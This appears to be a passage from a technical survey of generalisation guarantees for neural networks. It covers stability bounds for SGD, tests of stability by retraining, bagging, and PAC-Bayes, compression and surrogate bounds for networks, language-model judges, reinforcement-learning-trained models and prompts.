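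Ma, Sui and colleagues (2026) explain in *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks* why this forces step sizes to shrink as 1/t. The growth is polynomial in T only if the step sizes have a sum of order ln T.

Hardt and colleagues prove a bound for steps of at most c/t and a loss between 0 and 1. Until SGD first picks the differing example, the two runs are identical. The chance that it does so within the first t₀ steps is at most t₀/n. If it does so later, the steps have already become small, and from then on the distance can grow by a factor of at most about (T/t₀)^(Mc). Balancing the two cases gives

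γ ≤ (1 + 1/(Mc))/(n − 1) · (2cG²)^(1/(Mc+1)) · T^(Mc/(Mc+1))

For G = M = c = 1, n = 10,000 and ten passes, the bound is 0.09. For M = 10 it is above 4, so the bound depends heavily on M, which nobody knows for a typical network. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes the non-convex bound as "much weaker" than the convex one.

The c/t step-size schedule is also a severe restriction. With c = 1, the first 100,000 step sizes add up to about 12, and half of that comes from the first 240. Doubling the total would take about 18 billion steps. When Ma and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, step sizes of order 1/√t led to faster training and higher accuracy than step sizes of order 1/t.

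A small γ also rules out memorisation. By the random-label argument, an algorithm with γ ≤ 0.09 whose loss is never below the 0-1 loss must have an average training loss of at least 0.81 on random ten-class labels.

Gradient descent on the full dataset uses every example at every step, so it has no initial period in which the runs coincide. Hardt and colleagues could not prove any reasonable stability for it on non-convex losses, but they found that some common techniques improve the constants for SGD. For example, weight decay of strength μ replaces M with M − μ, so a strong enough penalty stops the growth. They also treat gradient clipping and dropout as reductions in G, which overstates the benefit. Both techniques shorten the steps, but the bound also uses G to convert distance into loss, and neither technique changes the loss of the finished model.

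In 2015, it was an open question how momentum, which adds part of the previous step to the current one, affects generalisation. Hardt and colleagues thought it might speed up training but make generalisation worse. The title of *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) suggests a more favourable answer.

### How far apart trained networks end up

Hardt and colleagues also trained pairs of networks on datasets that differed in one random example. They used the same random seed for both networks in a pair and measured the distance between their weights every 100 steps. The networks were small convolutional ones on MNIST and CIFAR-10, AlexNet on ImageNet and a recurrent language model on 929,000 words of text.

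The distance grew more slowly than linearly with the number of steps, even where the theory allowed exponential growth. It largely tracked the generalisation gap, and halving the step size roughly halved the gap. On ImageNet, step size affected the gap much more than model size did. For AlexNet, the distance grew considerably faster when the differing example appeared at the start of an epoch rather than at the end, as the proof suggests.

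These experiments show that the exponential growth is far too pessimistic for typical data. However, γ could still be large, because it covers every dataset and every test point, while the experiments only swap random examples in natural datasets. Stability also doesn't require the weights to stay close together, since reordering a network's hidden neurons can move its weights a long way without changing any prediction.

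### Averages and nearly convex networks

One response is to replace worst-case constants with averages over the data distribution, as Kuzborskij and Lampert do in *Data-Dependent Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2018). Their non-convex bound depends heavily on the expected curvature around the initial weights, so starting in a flat region improves the guarantee. However, Ma and colleagues list this result among those that still need step sizes of order 1/t. El Harzli, Nam and colleagues add in *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) that such bounds are typically vacuous once the number of steps far exceeds n, which is when we would expect a large network to interpolate.

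Deng, He and Su proposed locally elastic stability, which lets the permitted change depend on both the removed example and the test point. It takes the worst case over removed examples but averages over test points. Removing a photograph of a cat may change predictions on similar cats but hardly affect those on lorries, so this average can be far below the worst case over test points. But like hypothesis stability, it does not rule out the memorising function, so a guarantee for training error still needs a limit on the change at the removed example.

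Training can also be stable for very wide networks, because their loss is nearly convex close to the initial weights. With m neurons per layer and the usual scaling, the second derivatives of the network's output are of order 1/√m there. The loss then has downward curvature of at most C/√m for some constant C. If the step size α_t is small enough, a step on an example that both training sets share multiplies the distance between the two runs' weights by at most 1 + α_tC/√m. For example, if C = 1, the step sizes add up to 1,000 and each layer has a million neurons, these steps together multiply the distance by at most e ≈ 2.7. Richards and Kuzborskij (2021) take a similar approach to gradient descent on overparameterised shallow networks, without first replacing the network by a kernel method.

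The drawback is that the weights must stay close to their initial values. Zhao notes that theorems for this regime may explain why wide networks converge without explaining how they learn features.

### Stochastic Gauss–Newton

*Non-Asymptotic Optimization and Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gauss–Newton in Overparameterized Models* (Cayci, 2025) extends the analysis near the initial weights to deep networks and to stochastic Gauss–Newton, which adapts each step to the curvature. The method keeps a matrix that records how strongly the network's outputs have depended on each direction in weight space, summed over all steps so far. It adds λ times the identity matrix (damping) and multiplies each gradient by the inverse of the result. It then projects the weights back into a bounded set.

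Because the matrix is a running sum, steps shrink roughly as 1/t in any direction that keeps affecting the outputs. The analysis of ordinary SGD has to impose this rate, but here it follows from the method. The stability proof is harder, though, because two runs on different data build up different matrices, so even an example they share moves them differently. Cayci controls this difference for wide networks.

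The method is uniformly stable if the network is wide enough, the damping and learning rate are suitable, and the kernel is not degenerate. The kernel is degenerate if the output gradients on different examples are linearly dependent, and nearly so if two images are almost identical. The stability bound tightens as the network gets wider and as the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix along the training path increases.

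Cayci also proves that the training error converges, without needing the condition on the kernel. Both results cover regression with a loss that is strongly convex in the prediction, such as the squared error. They require smooth, bounded activations such as tanh, so they do not cover ReLU networks.

### Homogeneous networks

Ma and colleagues allow larger steps by looking only at the direction of the weights. A network is homogeneous of degree H if multiplying all its weights by c > 0 multiplies its output by c^H. A ReLU network with H layers and no bias terms is homogeneous of degree H, and so is a deeper network if all but H layers use normalised weights. The label predicted by a homogeneous network with weights w depends only on the direction w/‖w‖.

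The analysis uses the loss max(0, −y · f(x)), which is zero for any correct prediction. Its gradient at w is ‖w‖^(H−1) times its gradient at w/‖w‖, so a step of size α_t changes the direction of w as much as a step of size α_t‖w‖^(H−2) would on the unit sphere. For H = 3, this effective step size is α_t‖w‖. Gradient steps on misclassified examples pull the weights towards zero, because smaller weights reduce the loss. If ‖w‖ falls as 1/√t, steps of order 1/√t have an effective size of order 1/t, and the earlier stability argument applies on the sphere.

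The resulting bound on the expected gap is of order T^(a/(a+1))/n, where a is at least

4 · (ℓ_max + M/H) / ℓ_min

Here ℓ_max is the largest loss on the sphere and ℓ_min is the lowest population loss of any direction. Ma and colleagues give an example with ℓ_min = 1, ℓ_max ≈ 2.8 and M ≈ 17 to show that their conditions are compatible with fast training. These values make a at least 34. With these constants and 10,000 training examples, the full bound is about 0.9 after one pass and 8.6 after ten, although the loss never exceeds 2.8.

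The labels must be noisy enough that ℓ_min is above zero, and the training loss must stay above half of ℓ_min throughout training. Ma and colleagues justify the second condition by correctly noting that the gap is at least half of ℓ_min once the training loss falls below that level. However, this condition excludes networks that interpolate noisy labels.

The theorem also guarantees only that suitable step sizes exist whose expected size is at least of order 1/√t. An example is c/(t‖w‖), which depends on the current weights. The guarantee does not cover simply setting the step size to 1/√t. In an experiment with a three-layer ReLU network, c/(t‖w‖) and 1/√t reached about the same training accuracy, and both did better than 1/t.

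### Interpolating networks of minimum norm

El Harzli and colleagues study the result of training rather than its steps. They assume that training returns the ReLU network with the smallest weight norm among those whose outputs equal the labels, +1 or −1, on all training examples. For stability, they require that, with high probability, replacing one training example changes the output on a new input by at most some ε that shrinks as a power of n.

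The theorem assumes that the early layers' output, projected onto the main direction of the next layer, is already stable in this sense. It also assumes that the next layer's weight matrix is close to rank one, so that the layer passes on little more than a single number. Without bias terms, the later layers can only multiply this number by one factor if it is positive and by another if it is negative. To give the right labels at minimum norm, they must use the number in essentially the same way before and after the replacement.

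The number also cannot be close to zero on a training example, because the later layers would then need large weights to turn it into +1 or −1. So small changes in the early layers stay small at the output.

A network with no layer close to rank one can lose stability. El Harzli and colleagues construct a minimum-norm network whose early layers are stable but whose output changes by more than a fixed amount when one training example changes.

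Unlike the SGD results, the theorem does not limit the number of training steps or require the weights themselves to be stable. However, its bound multiplies the instability of the early layers by a large factor. Suppose some network fits the data with a norm of at most B in every layer. If the layer after the stable part has exactly rank one, a network with L layers multiplies the early instability by up to C(1 + B^(2L−k+1)), where k is the position of that layer and C is a constant. For B = 2, L = 5, k = 2 and C = 1, the factor is 513. If the early layers have an instability of 1/√n, about 26 million examples are needed for the bound to limit the change in the output to 0.1.

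Assuming a minimum norm is also an idealisation. Gradient descent with infinitely small steps approaches a solution that meets the first-order conditions for minimum norm, but El Harzli and colleagues acknowledge that a local minimum can meet these conditions without being a global one. They also define stability on fresh inputs, so it supports guarantees based on leave-one-out error, not training error.

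### Which conditions a practical network meets

| Condition | Result that needs it | A typical ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that shrink as 1/t | Hardt and colleagues, non-convex bound | Can meet it, but trains slowly |
| A smooth loss with moderate G and M | Hardt and colleagues, non-convex bound | Has corners, and its gradients grow with the norms of the layers |
| Great width, weights near their start, smooth activations | Cayci | Violates the last condition and usually learns features |
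| A training loss that stays well above zero | Ma and colleagues | Violates it if training continues to interpolation |
| Minimum norm, and a layer of nearly rank one after stable layers | El Harzli and colleagues | May have layers of low rank, but nobody has proved the rest |

None of these results covers an ordinary ReLU network trained to zero error with SGD and practical step sizes. This gap in the proofs is not evidence that such training is unstable on real data. For uniform stability, however, no proof can close the gap completely, because a procedure that fits random labels has a γ close to 1.

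### Testing stability by retraining

Without a proof, one could try to measure stability by removing examples and retraining. Kim and Barber (2021), in *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability*, show that such measurements can certify little. Let r be the probability that removing one of n training examples changes the prediction on a fresh input by more than a chosen amount. A black-box test may run the algorithm on any datasets but may not inspect its code. Suppose the test is meant to certify that r is at most 0.1, and must wrongly certify an unstable algorithm at most 10 per cent of the time, whatever the algorithm and the data.

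The simplest test splits the available data into k separate training sets. For each set, it trains with and without one example and compares the two predictions on one fresh input. Kim and Barber prove that no black-box test of this kind certifies a stable algorithm with probability above

0.1 · ((1 − r)/0.9)^k

and that the simple test often reaches this limit. With a single training set, even a perfectly stable algorithm passes only 11 per cent of the time, barely more often than an unstable one may. Passing with certainty takes 22 separate training sets, or 1.1 million examples for an algorithm that trains on 50,000.

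Resampling the same data does not help detect instability. A stable algorithm can be changed so that it returns a useless model whenever the training set contains one particular input that has a small probability in the data distribution. The changed algorithm can be unstable, but a test that never uses that input cannot distinguish it from the original. Knowing that the algorithm returns only simple models, such as linear ones, hardly helps, because the way it chooses among them can still be arbitrarily complex.

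This proof relies on an infinite set of possible inputs or labels. *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?* (Luo and Barber, 2024) extends the result to finite sets and limited computing budgets. The same formula applies if k is the total number of training examples in all runs, divided by n, so passing with certainty takes the equivalent of at least 22 full training runs. The limit on data also remains if the possible inputs far outnumber the examples used in all the runs, as they do for photographs, but unlabelled photographs then count towards the data. Luo and Barber conclude that, when data are limited, exhaustive search is essentially the only test that works for every algorithm.

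These limits apply only to tests that assume nothing about the algorithm. A proof that uses the algorithm's internal structure can avoid them, as the proof for nearest neighbours does. Someone with 22 times as much labelled data as the algorithm trains on would do better to use the data left over from training as a test set, which bounds the risk directly.

### Making any learner stable by bagging

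Bagging avoids the need to test for stability, because the theorem by Soloff and colleagues covers any learner with bounded predictions. If each example enters a bag with probability p instead of 1/2, their limit of 1/(4n) on the average squared change in a prediction becomes

p / (4n(1 − p))

With 10,000 examples, the root-mean-square change is at most 0.015 for p = 0.9, 0.005 for p = 0.5 and 0.0005 for p = 0.01. Smaller bags give more stability, but each model learns from less data. Soloff and colleagues show, by constructing a learner, that the bound is optimal up to a small constant factor.

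In simulations with 500 examples, regression trees and weakly penalised logistic regression were highly unstable, and a small neural network slightly exceeded the theoretical limit. Bagging with 10,000 bags, each containing half the data, made all three more stable.

The theorem assumes an average over all possible bags. Using a finite number of bags adds √(2π/number of bags) to the bound on the average change. This term is 0.25 for 100 bags and falls to 0.005 only at about 250,000. Training that many models would be impractical for large networks.

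This stability does not extend to the training examples, so a guarantee for training error has to use the worst-case change in a prediction, which can be as large as p. With 10,000 examples and a loss of slope 1, γ = 1/√n therefore requires bags of only about 100 examples. Feldman and Vondrák's mean-square bound then limits the generalisation gap to 0.19 at 95 per cent confidence, but a network trained on 100 photographs is likely to have a high error on the full training set.

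## Which approaches give usable numbers for neural networks

No stability proof covers typical network training, but a researcher can still compute a bound for one network on one dataset and compare it with the network's error on fresh data. Many published bounds apply to a noisy or compressed version of the network, or to an average over training sets, so we need to know what a bound covers before judging it. The baseline is again the bound we would get by using the same number of examples as a test set.

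### Noisy networks and compressed networks

PAC-Bayes gave the first non-vacuous bounds for large networks. In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy obtained them on MNIST for networks with many more parameters than training examples. Their guarantee covers a network with random noise in its weights.

Compressing the network made the noise unnecessary, though the resulting guarantees cover only the compressed model. In 2019, Zhou and co-authors obtained non-vacuous bounds on ImageNet with a prior that favours networks with short codes. In 2022, Lotfi and co-authors shortened the codes by training only within a random low-dimensional subspace of the weights and rounding the result to a few levels. In 2024 they extended the method to language models, where it bounds the loss in predicting the next token.

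The newest results start from a pretrained model and describe only the change that fine-tuning makes to it. If the pretrained model was fixed before the sample was drawn, it is part of the prior and adds nothing to the divergence, however many parameters it has.

### Language model judges

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps a model's original weights and adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix. Only these thin matrices need training, so only they need a description. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) apply this idea in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* to models that judge whether another model's answers are safe. They fine-tuned five judges with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on four datasets of labelled prompts and answers.

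Ordinary LoRA gave vacuous bounds for every judge and dataset, even with 300,567 examples, because its descriptions were too long. With that many examples, they took between 0.8 and 28 million bits. Lamb and colleagues therefore developed LoRA-GT, which trains as little as one number per layer to control the size of a fixed random change to the layer's weight matrices. For a judge with 32 layers, two bits per number make 64 bits, and a scale factor shared by all layers adds 16, for a total of 80. A separate scale factor for each layer would have raised the total to 576 bits. Apart from small overheads, the 80-bit description is 55 nats long, or 0.07 nats per example in a sample of 792.

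The table gives results at 95 per cent confidence for the largest Qwen3Guard judge, which has 8 billion parameters. The last column gives Langford's binomial bound for a test set of n examples with the same error.

| Dataset | n | Test error | PAC-Bayes bound | Bound from n test examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 0.158 | 0.360 | 0.18 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 0.143 | 0.265 | 0.16 |
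| Aegis | 28,984 | 0.151 | 0.178 | 0.155 |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 0.162 | 0.169 | 0.163 |

These bounds cover the rounded judge itself, with no added noise, so they apply to a deployable model. They are among the tightest PAC-Bayes results for models of this size.

The short description reduces accuracy. On BeaverTails, the same judge errs on 14.1 per cent of test examples with ordinary LoRA and 16.2 per cent with LoRA-GT. The worst case is the smallest Llama Guard judge on Aegis, whose error rises from 11.8 to 28.2 per cent. Most of the added error comes from training so few numbers, and little from rounding them. The best level of rounding depends on the sample size. Averaged over the judges, two bits per number gave the tightest bounds on the two small datasets and four bits on the two large ones, because on large datasets the extra bits loosen the bound less than the errors from coarser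 rounding do.

The guarantee also requires that the pretrained judge was not trained on the certification examples. All four datasets are public benchmarks, so their examples could be in its training data, and people outside the company that trained it may be unable to check.

### Models trained by reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model writes answers, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) gives a lower bound on the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way.

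The model chooses each token at random, with probabilities that depend on its weights, so the usual proofs do not apply directly. Zhu and colleagues rewrite this random choice by adding independent noise from a fixed Gumbel distribution to each candidate token's score and picking the token with the highest total, which reproduces the model's probabilities exactly. The noise does not depend on the weights, so the answer is a fixed function of the prompt, the noise and the model, and the compression argument works as before.

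They first trained a teacher with ordinary LoRA, then trained a much more compact student to imitate it, scoring the student on every token of its own answers. The student's update consists of 3,984 numbers, each rounded to one of five levels, and takes between 3,426 and 7,987 bits depending on the task. The search for a good model can use any number of parameters, because the bound penalises only the length of the final student's description. Without the teacher, the bounds were about 15 percentage points lower on average.

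In mathematics, with 456,285 problems, the description takes 7,726 bits. The theorem subtracts 7.7 percentage points for the description's length and another 1.0 for the randomness of the answers. To save computation, Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy on a random sample of 4,096 problems, which subtracts a further 2.2 points. The guaranteed accuracy is about 11 points below the measured accuracy. For writing database queries, with 2.5 million problems, the same calculation gives a gap of 6 points. Across the four tasks, the guaranteed accuracy exceeds the base model's accuracy by 9 to 51 points, which establishes that the student learned something that carries over to new problems.

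A test set would have done much better. The published settings are 200 training steps with 64 problems each, so the final runs used at most 12,800 problems for the teacher and as many for the student. More than 90 per cent of the mathematics problems therefore played no part in those runs. Measured on 4,096 unused problems, accuracy has a margin of 1.9 points by Hoeffding's inequality. That guarantee would also cover the teacher, which is more accurate than the student. (The student retained between 84 and 97 per cent of the teacher's accuracy.)

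### Prompts

A well-chosen prompt can make fine-tuning unnecessary, and a prompt has a very short description. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, treat each possible prompt as a model and use the probability a language model assigns to the prompt's text as the prior. The divergence is then minus the logarithm of that probability, so it is small for ordinary phrases and large for strange ones.

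Akinwande and colleagues had earlier used such a prior for image classification, with bounds often within a few percentage points of the test error, but only when data were plentiful. Madras and colleagues tightened the prior by first giving the language model a description of the prompt's purpose. Their task was to detect hate speech in online comments with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. An automated search that minimised the bound selected "Is this hate speech?", which has a complexity penalty of 17.4 nats under the informed prior. Without the description, the best prompt the search found had a penalty of 44.5 nats.

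The chosen prompt had a training error of 0.131 on 160 examples and a test error of 0.112. Its reported bound was 0.468, at 90 per cent confidence. The formula printed in the paper gives 0.61 for these values, and the reported number corresponds to half of the formula's last term. The reported bound still holds, because Maurer's form of the theorem gives 0.37. A test set of 160 examples with the same test error would give a bound of about 0.15.

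Madras and colleagues also tried an introduction optimised on prompts from a previous search, which gave a looser bound of 0.695. This prior is valid only if the previous search used different examples from those used to compute the bound.

### Certifying the original network through a surrogate

All these bounds require a model with a short description. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, instead bound the error of an unmodified network by comparing it with a simpler surrogate that is easier to certify. Whenever the original network errs, either the surrogate errs too or the two networks disagree. Hence

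error of the original ≤ error of the surrogate + rate of disagreement

Measuring disagreement requires fresh inputs but no labels, and the binomial bound uses the observed disagreement rate to give an upper limit on the true rate. The original network can have any architecture and be trained by any method.

The table gives bounds, at 99 per cent confidence, on the error rates of the original networks, which were a small convolutional network on MNIST and a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. A fifth of the available training examples was used to measure disagreement.

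| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate trained on a random subset | 1.8% | 17.4% |
| Surrogate with a PAC-Bayes bound | 4.8% | 28.1% |
| Surrogate with a compression bound | 3.5% | 35.1% |
| Surrogate that depends on few examples (Pick-To-Learn) | 3.9% | 57.1% |
| Partition of the input space, no surrogate | 86.6% | 90.6% |
| Weight norms, no surrogate | 3.1 × 10⁸ % | 3.8 × 10²¹ % |
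| *Measured test error* | 0.5% | 5.8% |

The best surrogate in the table is a network trained on a random part of the data and tested on the remaining labelled examples, which requires no learning theory. The PAC-Bayes surrogate for CIFAR-10 is nearly the same. Bazinet and colleagues trained its prior on 60 or 70 per cent of the data, and the posterior then moved only 1.6 nats from the prior, so the remaining examples acted almost as a test set for the prior.

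Much of the looseness comes from disagreement between the PAC-Bayes surrogate and the original network. On CIFAR-10, the surrogate has a certified error of 14.0 per cent, and accounting for the disagreement doubles this to 28.1 per cent. If the examples used to measure disagreement had kept their labels, testing the original networks on them would have given bounds of about 0.7 and 6.4 per cent. The method is therefore useful mainly when labels are scarce but unlabelled inputs are plentiful.

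The text experiment used two language models, DistilBERT and GPT-2, to classify product reviews as positive or negative. Their surrogates, which took about 2 kilobytes each, were trained on the original models' predictions for unlabelled reviews. The loss in this experiment was always below 0.18. For DistilBERT, the bound was 0.059, compared with a test loss of 0.012. The surrogate for GPT-2, the larger model, imitated it less well, and the bound was 0.152, compared with a test loss of 0.010.

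The disagreement bound can also certify that rounding a network's weights, which lets it run with fewer resources, has barely changed its error. This is possible even if no method gives a non-vacuous bound for the original or the rounded network. For the review classifiers, rounding to four bits raised the error by at most about 2 percentage points in the best cases.

### Computed values for norm-based bounds

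The weight-norm row is the closest available comparison for Rademacher complexity. Its MNIST bound, expressed as an error rate, is about 3 million. If the norms stayed the same and the bound fell as 1/√n, reducing it to 1, the largest possible error rate, would take about ten trillion times as much data.

Bazinet and colleagues attribute the size of these values to training with the cross-entropy loss, which keeps increasing the weight norms. Many other norm-based bounds cannot be computed because they contain unspecified constants. Truong's bounds for small MNIST problems are an exception.

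### Computing stability for one network

*Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, 2026) replaces the worst-case stability formulas for SGD with a direct calculation. It uses abstract gradient training, which follows a range of possible training runs at once.

Suppose up to k of the n training examples could be replaced by anything. At each training step, the method keeps a lower and an upper limit for every weight, far enough apart to include the value that any such dataset would have produced. After training, it passes a test example through the network with each weight free to take any value between its final limits, which gives an interval for the loss. If two datasets each differ from the real one in at most k examples, the losses of the networks trained on them differ by at most the width of this interval on that test example. The calculation does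 not assume the loss is convex or smooth.

For k = 1, the width bounds the effect of replacing one example in the dataset at hand. By the renaming identity, the expected generalisation gap depends on the average of this effect over all datasets that D might produce, and a single dataset may be unusually stable. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker solve this with smooth sensitivity, a tool from privacy research. Let s(S) be the effect of replacing one example in S, and let d(S, S*) be the number of examples in which S and S* differ. For some b > 0 fixed in advance, define

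B(S) = max over all datasets S* of s(S*) · exp(−b · d(S, S*))

B(S) is never below s(S), because S* can be S itself. Datasets far from S also count, but with a discount. Replacing one example in S changes each distance by at most 1, so it changes ln B by at most b. McDiarmid's inequality therefore applies to ln B, and with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample,

expected gap ≤ B(S) · exp( b√(n ln(1/δ)/2) + nb²/8 )

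With b = 1/√n, the last factor is 3.9 at δ = 0.05, whatever the sample size.

To bound B, we need to bound the effect of one more replacement after k others, and the box for k + 1 replacements does this. A box for many replacements is also valid for fewer, so we need only a few boxes. One of them must allow every example to change, and the result is useful only if that box gives a finite range for the loss.

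Extending a stability measurement from one dataset to the average over datasets loosens the bound. If the effect of replacing one training example is 1/n on the observed dataset and at most (k + 1)/n on datasets up to k replacements away, then for n = 500 the bound on the expected generalisation gap is 0.066. Under the stronger assumption that the effect is at most 1/n on every dataset, the expected gap is at most 0.002.

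### From half-moons to language model embeddings

Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker began with half-moons, an artificial task of separating two interlocking crescents of points in the plane, using up to 10,000 training points. They then used 500 training examples for each of three harder tasks: telling odd from even MNIST digits, with each image reduced to 50 numbers; telling animals from vehicles and similar objects in ImageNet photographs, using fixed features from a ResNet18; and detecting hate speech on Twitter, using fixed embeddings from language models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. The certified network usually had a single hidden layer of 16 neurons. In the hate speech task, the guarantee therefore covers only a small classifier on top of the language model.

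In these experiments, the bounds on the cross-entropy gap were orders of magnitude tighter than the analytical SGD bound of Hardt and colleagues. They were also competitive with the values obtained by numerically estimating the constants in the older formulas. Those values carry no guarantee, and the one based on the data-dependent bound of Kuzborskij and Lampert repeatedly fell below the true gap. Computing 100 boxes for a network trained for 100 steps took between 2 and 3.5 seconds.

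The bounds loosen with longer training and deeper networks. Interval arithmetic lets every weight take its worst value independently of the others, although no real dataset would produce that combination. Each layer multiplies the resulting excess, and each training step adds to it. Larger batches and stronger gradient clipping reduce the effect, and exact methods can remove it but require much more computation. On ImageNet features, the experiments go up to five hidden layers and 1,000 steps, so certifying the full training of a modern network is far from feasible.

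On half-moons, the test point with the largest possible change in loss, found by searching the whole plane, usually lay far from any data. The method therefore averages over test points for the harder tasks. The average requires separate validation examples, and these experiments used 500 or 1,000, at least as many as for training.

With 1,000 labelled validation examples, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error rate of the trained network to within 0.039. The stability certificate instead concerns the generalisation gap averaged over all training sets of the same size. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker also sketch a bound for the one trained network. For 500 examples, it multiplies the largest possible change in loss between any two training sets by about 56, so it is small only if the algorithm returns almost the same network whatever the data.

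### What it costs to hold out data

Comparing a bound computed from n training examples with one computed from n test examples favours the test set, because it ignores that the test examples could have been used for training. Lamb and colleagues made the comparison fairer by fixing the total amount of data, holding out between 0.1 and 50 per cent of it, and computing a test-set bound from the held-out part.

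The PAC-Bayes bound was tighter than the test-set bound when very little data was held out, by up to 0.27 on Egida. The test-set bound became tighter when about 10 per cent was held out on Egida and OpenAI Moderation, and about 1 per cent on Aegis. On BeaverTails, the two stayed within 0.03 of each other. Egida is the smallest dataset, and 10 per cent of it is only 79 examples, so even there the advantage of using all the data for both training and computing the bound disappears quickly.

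This comparison understates the advantage of a test set, which also allows a more accurate model. On Egida, the large Qwen3Guard judge has a test error of 0.097 with ordinary LoRA. If training on a tenth less data leaves this error about the same, 79 held-out examples would bound it by about 0.17. The compressed judge makes more mistakes, and its PAC-Bayes bound is 0.360.

Lamb and colleagues reply that a test-set bound ignores a model's complexity. It gives the same guarantee to a thousand-bit adaptation and a million-bit one if their test errors are equal. The reply is fair if a longer description makes good performance on new data less likely, which is a claim about how well bounds rank models.

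### Whether the measures rank networks correctly

Even a vacuous bound could be useful if it ranked networks in the right order. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2020), Jiang and co-authors trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks with systematically varied settings and checked whether over 40 measures rose and fell with the generalisation gap. Some norm-based bounds were negatively correlated with this gap, so networks with larger bounds tended to generalise better. Nagarajan and Kolter had found the same problem when they varied the amount of training data.

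In *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020), Dziugaite and co-authors built on this study and argued that averaging results as it did can hide failures. A measure could rank networks correctly when only their width varies and in reverse when only the learning rate varies, yet still have a decent average score. They proposed judging a measure by whether it ranks networks well in every such family of comparisons, as a real explanation of generalisation should.

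We can make a smaller check of this kind with the judges of Lamb and colleagues by comparing ordinary LoRA with LoRA-GT for each judge, dataset and loss. In all 40 cases, ordinary LoRA has the vacuous bound but the lower test loss. The published LoRA results are those with the lowest test loss, which favours LoRA slightly. Description length therefore determines how tight the certificate is, but it does not identify the better model.

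In LoRA-GT, how well the bounds rank the judges depends on the amount of data. On BeaverTails, the bounds put the five judges in the same order as their test errors, apart from one tie. The complexity term is tiny there, so the bounds are close to the training errors. On Egida, the judge with the lowest test error has only the fourth-best bound.

Lamb and colleagues also used the bound to choose between nine versions of one judge. Averaged over the four datasets, the chosen versions had a test error of 0.217. Choosing by the error on a held-out tenth of the data gave 0.209, and the best possible choice would have given 0.200. Nearly all the difference between the two methods comes from Egida, where the version chosen using the bound had an error of 0.204 and the one chosen using held-out data had an error of 0.168.

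Results for prompt search are more favourable. The prompt that Madras and colleagues found by minimising the bound had a test error of 0.112, compared with 0.141 for a longer prompt found by maximising training accuracy. The confidence intervals overlap, so the difference may be due to chance. For stability certificates, Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker warn that a change that lowers the bound may only have tightened the certificate's intervals, without affecting generalisation.

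Some methods rank networks without starting from a bound. Lyle (2022), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, connects training speed with Bayesian model selection, which selects the model that gives the training data the highest probability. By the chain rule, the logarithm of this probability is the sum of the log probabilities of each example given the ones before it. A model that predicts well after few examples therefore scores highly. Lyle derives estimates of this sum from the losses during training and uses analogous scores to rank neural networks. Like leave-one-out error, the sum measures how well a model predicts examples it has not yet been trained on.
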